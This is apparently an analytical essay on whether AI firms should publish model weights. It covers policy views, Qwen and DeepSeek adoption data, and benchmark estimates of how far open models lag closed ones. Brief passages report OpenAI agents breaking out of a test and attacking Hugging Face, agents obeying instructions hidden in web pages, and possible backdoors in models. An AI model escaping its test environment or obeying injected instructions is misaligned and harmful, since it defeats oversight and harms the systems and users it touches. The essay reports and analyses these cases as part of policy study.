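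OpenAI acts on the preparation view in its products. It announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it would give approved defenders more advanced hacking tools than ordinary users get. A week later its president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that several firms had released open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones in hacking. He said another, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name it, but he linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

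To show how quickly defenders could work, Brockman described a test on his own website, in which ChatGPT found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and repaired them within about an hour. But his site was simple, and he gave the model full control. A hospital or an electricity company can't hand over its systems so freely, and it may have to keep old equipment running while it makes repairs. Brockman also has a commercial interest, because OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, though he tells readers that competitors' tools would work too.

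Others go further and say developers should never publish some capabilities. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, takes this position in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). He argues that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a similar worry about biology in a statement the company published in July 2026. He said a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years, even at the pace of the American Covid vaccine programme. He said testing should decide whether such a model is released, and did not rule out release.

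In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg briefly sounded much like Papadatos when he said Meta should be careful about which models it opened. But the letter gave no threshold and didn't mention defenders, so it supports only the general idea that some models should stay closed.

The premises of the preparation view are:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear in closed models first, so defenders get some warning.
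2. Publishing the weights ends the preparation period for good.
3. Defenders can use the period to reduce the harm that attackers later do.
4. For some capabilities no realistic delay is long enough, so developers should not publish them at all.

Toner's argument gives little support to the last of these. If the cost of matching a capability keeps falling, a firm that never publishes it only delays when others get it. She also doubts that adaptation will be enough if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together, and she leaves the danger of AI systems escaping human control out of her argument.

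Any developer can end the preparation period by publishing, which is the main difficulty for a single firm. OpenAI had limited its most advanced hacking tools to trusted defenders since early 2026, but Brockman still expected GLM-5.3 to speed up the threat. The preparation view gives good reason to think that closed developers' combined restraint has value, but one firm's share of that value depends on how soon someone else would have published.

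### The influence view

Lambert set out much of this view in August 2025 in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, which called for the United States to invest in open models. His main concern is research. Scientists outside the big companies test their ideas on whatever open models they can get, and their results help the people who build on the same models. Most research on the kind of reinforcement learning behind R1, then among the most active areas, was being done on Qwen models. Lambert expected the benefits in reputation and "soft power" to go to China, as they had gone to the United States when American firms published their research freely.

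At the time, Meta was the only American company that regularly released its best models openly. Lambert compared Meta to one runner racing against a team of five. He wanted the United States to support at least one laboratory devoted to open models and equipped with more than 10,000 of the most advanced chips.

Lambert also worried about the Chinese models themselves, including possible hidden backdoors, insecure code and political censorship. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Daniel Remler (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over the countries that depend on them, and spreads the party's ideology and the models' security flaws even if no official does anything. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

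Remler reports that agents (models that carry out tasks with other software) running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on American models. The Next Web reports that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete that part of the test.

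Two other Washington think tanks have raised concerns about competition. Lauryn Williams of CSIS warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that fear of open models is helping China gain ground, and notes that Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models.

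Put together, these arguments have four premises:

1. Developers and researchers build on the best open model they can get, whoever made it.
2. When one firm stops releasing its weights, other firms fill the gap.
3. A developer gains influence over research, products and values when people build on its models.
4. The firms that fill the gap have weaker safeguards, or answer to a government that users have reason to distrust.

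On these premises, a firm that is alone in withholding its weights removes a safer option and leaves people with a riskier one. Few writers make the whole argument. Lambert mostly wants investment in open models, and Remler doesn't call for American firms to publish more weights in any of his six recommendations. Zuckerberg comes closest in the 2026 essay for Meta, where he says a policy that slows American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

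The premise about safeguards is stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal can get around the refusals of any open-weight model, so gains little when a careless developer replaces a careful one. Honest users usually run a model unmodified, and they are the victims if their agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The influence view is therefore stronger for accidents, espionage and censorship than for deliberate misuse.

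### How the sides answer each other

Holders of the preparation view reply to the replacement view that even a delay of months is useful, because if an equivalent appears six months later, defenders have had six months to prepare. Some of their opponents accept this. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Lambert defended open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's capability "a total blessing". Zuckerberg also concedes in his 2026 essay that when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, it may be safer to take more time. Neither concession settles whether one firm can create such a delay by itself.

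Defenders of open weights reply that the preparation period doesn't help people who can't get the closed models. Their main example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more.

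Papadatos calls that claim overstated. Brockman answers that organisations should apply for special access before they need it, though this helps only those that did so before an attack began. The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct honest defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because a suitable open model already existed and Hugging Face needed no new release.

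Amodei disputes Zuckerberg's claim that wide access helps defenders most. He thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more, and that the answer may differ between hacking and biology. Zuckerberg also treats biology separately. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he would tighten control over physical materials and speed up approval of new medicines. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but that would be too late for any weights Meta had already published.

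Lambert's another reply to the preparation view is that running a model is harder than downloading it. He guessed that a model on the scale of Mythos would need about a hundred data-centre chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, and warned readers not to treat these figures as facts. A cost like that would stop a teenager but not a government or a successful criminal gang. The cost also falls over time, as Toner's argument implies. Lambert allows that hacking may prove to be a red line, beyond which publishing weights is "morally grey", but he objects to letting a single private company judge how secure the world's essential software is.

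Amodei disagrees with the influence view and argues that the main danger from China doesn't come from open weights. He most fears a model that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army or security services, which American firms can't prevent by publishing their own weights. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop large-scale distillation of American models. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which he says would have to be worldwide and include China. Such a rule would bind every firm, so none would hold back alone. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones faced more obstacles, but Amodei opposes a ban on open models and says his company has never asked for one.

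According to Willison (2025), Lambert believes people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. Even a company that runs the weights on its own machines can't rule out a hidden flaw, because the developer hasn't published the training data. If an American firm withholds its weights, a company that can't use Chinese models may turn to a closed model or keep an older open one. This weakens the influence view, because the company adds nothing to China's influence, and the replacement view, because no rival replaces what the company has lost.

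### The five points on which they part

The first disagreement is over who leads. A firm whose model is no better than the open models already available can't delay anything by withholding it, so the replacement view is most convincing for firms that have fallen behind. The preparation view is stronger for the firm in the lead. How leadership is measured also matters, because attackers want the most capable model, while influence depends on how many people build on a model.

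The sides also differ on how long the lag is. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is for hacking, while Lambert's 6 to 18 months is for capabilities in general. A few months may be enough to repair the most important software but not to develop a vaccine, so the same lag could be useful against hacking and nearly worthless against a biological threat.

The replacement and influence views both assume that rivals will keep publishing, so a third point is whether the new leaders hold back. Z.AI planned to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested the model, and DeepSeek has now set conditions for its most capable models. If such measures lead to real delays, a firm that withholds its weights is less likely to be acting alone, but if they are brief or not carried out, rivals will soon publish substitutes.

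The fourth is whether rivals' progress depends on what others release. The replacement view is strongest if every developer could have reached the same level independently. If rivals learn from a firm's weights, withholding those weights also slows the rivals down. But rivals may also learn from closed models through distillation, by training on their outputs. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable 5, a closed model. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that distillation can explain how well Kimi K3 performs.

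The last point is how long one firm's restraint delays a release, measured from the date it could have published to the date a rival publishes something equally capable. On the replacement view, the delay is close to zero. The preparation view depends on the delay being long enough for defenders to do something useful. Someone who holds the influence view would weigh the delay against the users who leave for other developers in the meantime.

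## Whether Qwen and DeepSeek really lead, by downloads, use and capability

People download and adapt Qwen more than any other open-weight model family. DeepSeek has far fewer downloads but leads among the very largest models. Neither company has kept the lead in capability among open models for long. Most of the evidence on use comes from Hugging Face, whose download counts for the models it hosts need careful interpretation.

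### What the download counts measure

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. By their count, Qwen's total downloads passed Llama's in September 2025, at 325.4 million against 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had almost twice as many as Llama, with 942.1 million against 476.0 million. DeepSeek was far behind both and overtook Mistral only in January 2026, with 128.2 million.

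Qwen's monthly lead is larger still. In December 2025 its models had 87.5 million downloads, compared with 61.3 million for eight other leading developers combined, including Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI. In February 2026 the figures were 153.6 million and 71.2 million, though Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that month probably raised Qwen's total.

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever any computer requests a model's files, and many of those computers are running automatic tests. Tests of software that uses language models may download a small one after every change to the code. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) reports an extreme case in which one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had 50.5 million downloads within 30 days of its release and raised the average for the top models of its size from 0.57 million to 5.51 million.

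Automatic requests inflate Qwen's lead but probably don't explain all of it. Qwen's two most downloaded models, both with 2 billion parameters or fewer, together had 381.8 million downloads by late May 2026. Subtracting these from Qwen's March total would still leave about 560 million, more than Llama's total with its automatic downloads included.

Other gaps in the data lead to undercounting. Hugging Face's figures leave out ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, so they probably miss many downloads in China. A hosting company can also download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Downloads therefore understate the use of large models most, because few people can run them themselves. Interconnects reports that the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese one. That could have taken a single download, however many programmers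 now use Composer.

### Alibaba's claim of 3 billion

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. A Hugging Face report published a day earlier counted 2,045 million that year. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared the two numbers and concluded that Qwen's lead was smaller than Alibaba claimed.

But the numbers cover different platforms and periods. According to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), Hugging Face counted downloads from its own site in the first seven months of 2026, while Alibaba gave a cumulative total for all platforms. The state newspaper China Daily gave the same explanation in an article that the Chinese trade body CCPIT republished as *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). In *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta,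 Google* (2026), however, Rai reported that all 3 billion downloads came in the previous six months.

The cumulative reading fits the other evidence better. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models alone. Adding these to Hugging Face's count for 2026 gives about 2.8 billion, excluding 2025 downloads of Qwen3 and any from ModelScope. A cumulative total above 3 billion is believable, though Alibaba is the only source for it. If the figure covered only six months, platforms other than Hugging Face would have had to supply more than a billion downloads.

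Lambert and Brand's 942.1 million looks low beside these figures, given that it covers more than two years. Their count stops at the end of February 2026, so it misses five of Hugging Face's seven months. They also leave out some types of model, such as embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search software, and they removed abnormal spikes from the pre-July 2025 data. But even in 2026, Hugging Face counted an average of about 292 million Qwen downloads a month, nearly twice what Lambert and Brand found for February.

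Comparing developers within one count is safer than comparing them across several. In Hugging Face's figures for 2026, Qwen had nine times as many downloads as Meta (227 million) and nearly five times as many as Google (418 million).

### Which models people build on

Derivatives are better evidence of influence than downloads, because making one requires choosing a model and doing some work on it. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count derivatives that name a model on their list and have more than five downloads, excluding copies only converted to run on a home computer.

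Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. Chinese developers together had 70 per cent in February, which leaves about one percentage point for DeepSeek and the others combined. Developers admire and use DeepSeek's models but seldom publish derivatives of them.

Spam has distorted this series too. Lambert and Brand say Qwen became the most popular starting point as early as June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's spike to spam that got past their filter. September 2024, when Qwen2.5 came out, is a sounder date for the start of Qwen's rise.

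In its August report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, and much of the difference is probably due to a looser definition of a derivative. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) had found more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The same ratio would put the broader count for August at about 268,000.

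Many of the derivatives in Hugging Face's count involve little new training. One of the largest publishers is Unsloth, a community account that compresses other developers' models and prepares them for fine-tuning, according to the August report as quoted by Constellation Research. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, describes a layer of such intermediaries between the original developers and users. According to the spring review, independent developers' share of downloads grew from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

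These intermediaries make national shares harder to interpret. A person who downloads a compressed Qwen model from an independent account may add nothing to Alibaba's total. This may be one reason broad counts give China a smaller share than Lambert and Brand's 56 per cent. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, Longpre's study put China's share of downloads of popular new models at 44.2 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the United States and 13.9 per cent for individual users.

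### Small models and large ones

Small models dominate overall download totals, so it helps to compare models of similar size. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. The table shows the combined downloads of each developer's models on those lists.

| Parameters | Most downloads | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Alibaba, 186 million | Google, 54 million |
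| 1–5 billion | Alibaba, 681 million | Meta, 163 million |
| 7–9 billion | Alibaba, 292 million | Meta, 268 million |
| 10–50 billion | Alibaba, 111 million | OpenAI, 68 million |
| 50–100 billion | Meta, 48 million | Alibaba, 28 million |
| 100–250 billion | OpenAI, 38 million | Mistral, 21 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek, 71 million | Meta, 25 million |

Qwen is strongest in models that fit on a phone, a laptop or a single data-centre chip. Across all the models Lambert and Brand track, Qwen has 44 per cent of downloads below 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has 47 per cent above 250 billion. American developers still lead between 50 and 250 billion, which does not show in the overall totals. Lifetime totals favour older models, though, and Meta's lead in its size class comes entirely from models it released in 2023 and 2024.

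To judge newer models more fairly, Lambert and Brand use the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. It compares a model with others of its size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ the tenth-highest figure in its size class at *t* days

A score above 1 means that the model is on course to be among the ten most downloaded of its size. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest figure for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 2.4 million ÷ 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only slightly more downloads at the same age, 2.7 million, but it scored 13.1 because the tenth-highest figure in its size class was about 206,000.

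The score depends heavily on the baseline. In January 2026 Lambert divided by the median of the top ten, and later by the tenth place. After 90 days, gpt-oss-120b scored 40 on the January version and 21.7 on the later one, with about the same number of downloads.

A model with a low early score can also succeed later. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59. By 23 May, less than six months after its release, it had 16 million, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. The increase might reflect new users or a few automated systems, and it's impossible to tell which from download counts alone.

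### Use through a hosting service

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, records how much text each model processes, so a model that people use heavily counts for more than one they download but rarely use. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on each month's ten most used open models.

Meta had 37.4 per cent of the tokens in January 2025, but by August no Llama model was in the top ten. The data cover only those ten, so some customers may still have been using Llama. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had as much as 75.6 per cent in June 2025. By January 2026 DeepSeek was down to 31.1 per cent, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released the month before, had 27.2 per cent.

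Lambert and Brand say the different measures of use agree closely. They do for countries, since the Chinese share on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent in 14 months. They agree less closely on companies, because Qwen leads in downloads and derivatives while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. This is probably because people run small models on their own machines, which OpenRouter doesn't track, and pay someone else to run the large ones.

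OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing a line of code. Xiaomi's rapid rise suggests they have little loyalty, which supports the replacement view's assumption that users can easily move to a substitute. A company that has fine-tuned a model and built a product around it would find switching harder.

### Use in scientific research

Scientific papers provide a check that doesn't depend on Hugging Face or a hosting company. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models, then used software to filter out those whose authors only mentioned a model or used one to help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 in which researchers had studied a model or used one as a research tool.

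Dunivin looked separately at papers that used only one model family, because researchers who compare models have to include several, whatever they prefer. The table gives the share of each kind of paper that used each family in 2026.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI's closed models) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
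| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

Qwen clearly leads the other open families on both measures. Llama is losing ground, with 12.0 per cent of single-family papers in 2025. DeepSeek is famous but not widely used in research, perhaps because few laboratories can run such large models.

Much of the demand for Chinese models comes from China. Dunivin estimated how likely a paper that used a single model family was to use each kind of model, adjusting for the paper's date and field. In 2026, a paper with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 per cent chance of using a Chinese open-weight model. A paper with no apparent link to China had a 9.2 per cent chance of using one, about half its 18.5 per cent chance of using an open-weight model from elsewhere.

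This counts against the influence view, which assumes that people build on the best open model regardless of who made it. If so, scientists outside China should have moved to Qwen at about the same rate as those inside it. Hugging Face likewise finds that models tend to get the most use in the region where they were developed, and suggests that language is one reason. A Western firm that withholds its weights may therefore lose fewer users to Chinese developers than the download totals imply.

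The estimate has a serious weakness, however, because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5 per cent of the single-family papers that used Qwen in 2026, and the rest could change the result. Papers also appear months after the research, and they don't usually show whether researchers chose a model for its quality, its price or its familiarity.

### The most capable open model

Lambert and Brand use two public rankings to compare capability, which matters more to an attacker than popularity. Arena turns its visitors' votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines the results of many standard tests into one index.

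The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on both rankings in late 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026. The lead in quality was much smaller than the lead in use. Lambert and Brand explain that people choose the best open model by default, so a slightly better model can get many more downloads. Meinhardt and colleagues were more cautious in December 2025, writing that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead".

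Both rankings have limits. Arena ranks models by which answers voters prefer, so Meta could do very well there with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. Lambert and Brand use ratings that adjust for style, such as length and formatting, but votes on chat answers are still weak evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network. Artificial Analysis's tests are closer to real work, though an average can hide a weakness in one field.

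No single Chinese company has kept the lead. DeepSeek held it with V3 and then R1. When Qwen3 came out in April 2025, *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, a newsletter article, suggested that the new model might displace R1 after only a few months. In the summer of 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the best-performing open model to date, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and within weeks Alibaba released the weights of a rival, Qwen3.8-Max. The downloadable version handles only text, while the version Alibaba hosts also accepts images, so a score for the hosted model may not describe what people can download.

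Some of the companies that compete for first place have few users. At the start of 2026, Interconnects compared the adoption of models from Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax to "a rounding error". Yet if another firm withholds its weights, any of these companies could end the resulting delay by releasing its own.

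## How many months open models trail closed ones in general ability

In 2026 researchers estimated that the best open-weight models were between two and ten months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Much of the disagreement comes from the tests they used. Open models do better on tests with public questions than on tests with secret ones, so one researcher can find a lag of four months while another finds eight.

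### How to measure a lag

Measuring a lag takes four steps:

1. Choose a test and fix a score on it.
2. Find the date of the first closed model to reach that score.
3. Find the date of the first open-weight model to reach it.
4. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. It was the first model to reach certain scores on several tests. DeepSeek's R1, released 130 days (about 4.3 months) later on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to reach those scores.

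The lag behind o1-preview was 4.3 months by one test, but other tests give longer lags. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, combined several tests of reasoning into one score. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview, and the updated R1 of May 2025 closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 article, used WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in machine learning. No open model had matched o1-preview on those tasks eleven months after its release.

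How long open models trail closed ones depends on when open developers release something better, so a difference in scores on a single day doesn't measure it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science questions and by 29 on hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek released a better open model, R1, within weeks.

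The measured lag also depends on whether researchers date an open model by its announcement or by the release of its weights. Developers often announce a model before they publish its weights, and the analyst firm RedMonk found that the wait is getting longer overall. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on RedMonk's analysis, the reasons for the wait are also shifting from safety checks to business. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Using the announcement date makes the lag 11 days shorter, which hardly matters if the lag is six months but would matter if it were one.

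### Looking backward and looking forward

Researchers usually measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the best closed model was at the level of today's best open model. The forward-looking lag is how long an open model will take to match today's best closed model. A firm thinking of withholding its weights would prefer to know the forward-looking lag, because it shows how long others will need to reach the level the firm has just reached. But nobody can know that figure until an open model has caught up.

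The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 is both the backward-looking lag for January 2025 and the forward-looking lag for September 2024. Nobody could have calculated it in September 2024, because R1 had not yet been released.

Averaging only the recent cases in which an open model has already caught up underestimates how long open models will take to match the newest closed ones. Suppose two closed models set records on different tests in January. An open model matches one of them in March, but by June none has matched the other. The average would include the two-month lag and omit the one that has already lasted five months. Researchers avoid this bias by dating each lag by when the open model caught up.

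A backward-looking lag also grows between releases. If an open model at release matches the closed frontier of three months earlier, and no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to five months. An estimate based only on release days therefore measures the lag at its shortest, and an average over every day in a period gives a longer lag from the same data.

### Epoch AI's estimates

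Epoch AI's index of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines each model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. In November 2024, Epoch AI had estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones.

In October 2025 Epoch AI used the index to estimate that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and by 7 points (0 to 14). The intervals are wide partly because the gap varied. Open developers needed about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 the largest version of Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September.

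In May 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate covering 1 January to 28 May of that year. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in scores averaged 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

These two results don't seem to fit together. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since early 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take more than four months:

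8 points ÷ 15 points a year × 12 months = 6.4 months

The explanation is how the researchers defined catching up. A model's ECI varies slightly with the selection of benchmarks, so they recalculated the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When they instead required the open model's ECI itself to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 in the calculation.

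Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends on which rule is used. Moonshot released the model in April 2026, and it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. By the strict rule, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so it was at least five months behind on its release day. But the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro), so K2.6 could easily count as level under the looser rule, which would make the lag shorter.

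Epoch AI can thus show that closed models were ahead for four months, and it estimates that open models took six months to score as high. Six months is the better figure for someone who wants to know when equal ability becomes available. The small difference from 6.4 months is unsurprising, since the frontier advances in jumps and not at a steady 15 points a year. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

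The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the researchers averaged the lag differently the second time.

In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind closed ones on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best AI of any kind within a year. That lag is more relevant to the many people who cannot run a model with a trillion parameters.

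### Public and private tests

Epoch AI's index mixes tests with public questions and tests with private ones. A 2026 study separated the two, applying the four-step method to nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It set a threshold at roughly every five percentage points, which produced about 110 measurements. The study estimated that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

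A public benchmark score can overstate a model's general ability for two reasons. The benchmark's questions and answers may be on the web, so a developer can collect them by accident with other training text, and the model then partly remembers the answers. Or the developer can deliberately train the model on very similar tasks. Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy with reinforcement learning, because developers can build practice tasks that closely imitate the published ones. The model then improves more on that kind of task than on anything else.

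Closed developers can do both of these things too, so public benchmarks understate the lag only if open developers gain more from doing them. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and it warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. Open developers may gain more because those with few customers depend heavily on published scores for attention, while large closed developers get feedback from millions of paying users. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured how much each developer trains towards the tests.

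The best direct comparison comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek's published results with its own. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI chose, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

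The table gives some of CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 44% | 60% |
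| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro was level with or close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests and 16 or 17 points behind on the two private ones. But the tests differ in more than secrecy. Many models score above 90 per cent on the science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a better model to pull ahead. V4 Pro also scored only 32 per cent, against 46 for Opus 4.6, on a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI has made public. The 17-benchmark study has a similar problem, because all three of its reasoning tests, where open models were furthest behind, are private. Open models may therefore trail further on private tests partly because of what those tests measure.

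### How CAISI arrives at eight months

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. It treats each AI model as a student. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model answers the question correctly is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The probability of a correct answer is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards one as ability increases further. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because it estimates difficulty too, it can compare models even if they answered different questions.

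CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the questions that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

Two months later CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which it called probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the lag was about six months.

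CAISI changed its tests between April and June, so the drop in its estimate of the lag from eight months to six does not show that the gap narrowed. Its overall score for V4 Pro gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning. The later evaluation dropped that subject, and with it ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, the private programming test that CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro's 44. Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the public science test, however, GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

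CAISI's comparison is also between Chinese and American models. It measures the open-weight lag only because the best open models happened to be Chinese and the best closed ones American.

### The lag on Artificial Analysis's index

Estimates of the lag based on the Artificial Analysis index tend to be the shortest. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), took every open model that had beaten all earlier open ones on the index (23 of 324) and matched each with the first closed model to score at least as high. On 17 June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The smallest lag on record was 2.2 months, for V4 Pro against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the largest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3.

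V4 Pro was two months behind by this calculation and eight by CAISI's. The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference. CAISI included secret questions on which V4 Pro did badly, while the tests DeepSeek chose also put the model about two months behind. A model can trail by a short time and still score much lower. On 17 June GLM-5.2 had 51 points on the index, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 60.

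A single index can also hide large differences between subjects. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extends a straight line through the lags on the main Artificial Analysis index until it reaches zero on that date, which Dborin offered half as a joke. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and averaged the results, the lag was almost constant at just under five months. He noted that much of the models' total improvement had been in coding.

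### Kimi K3 and later models

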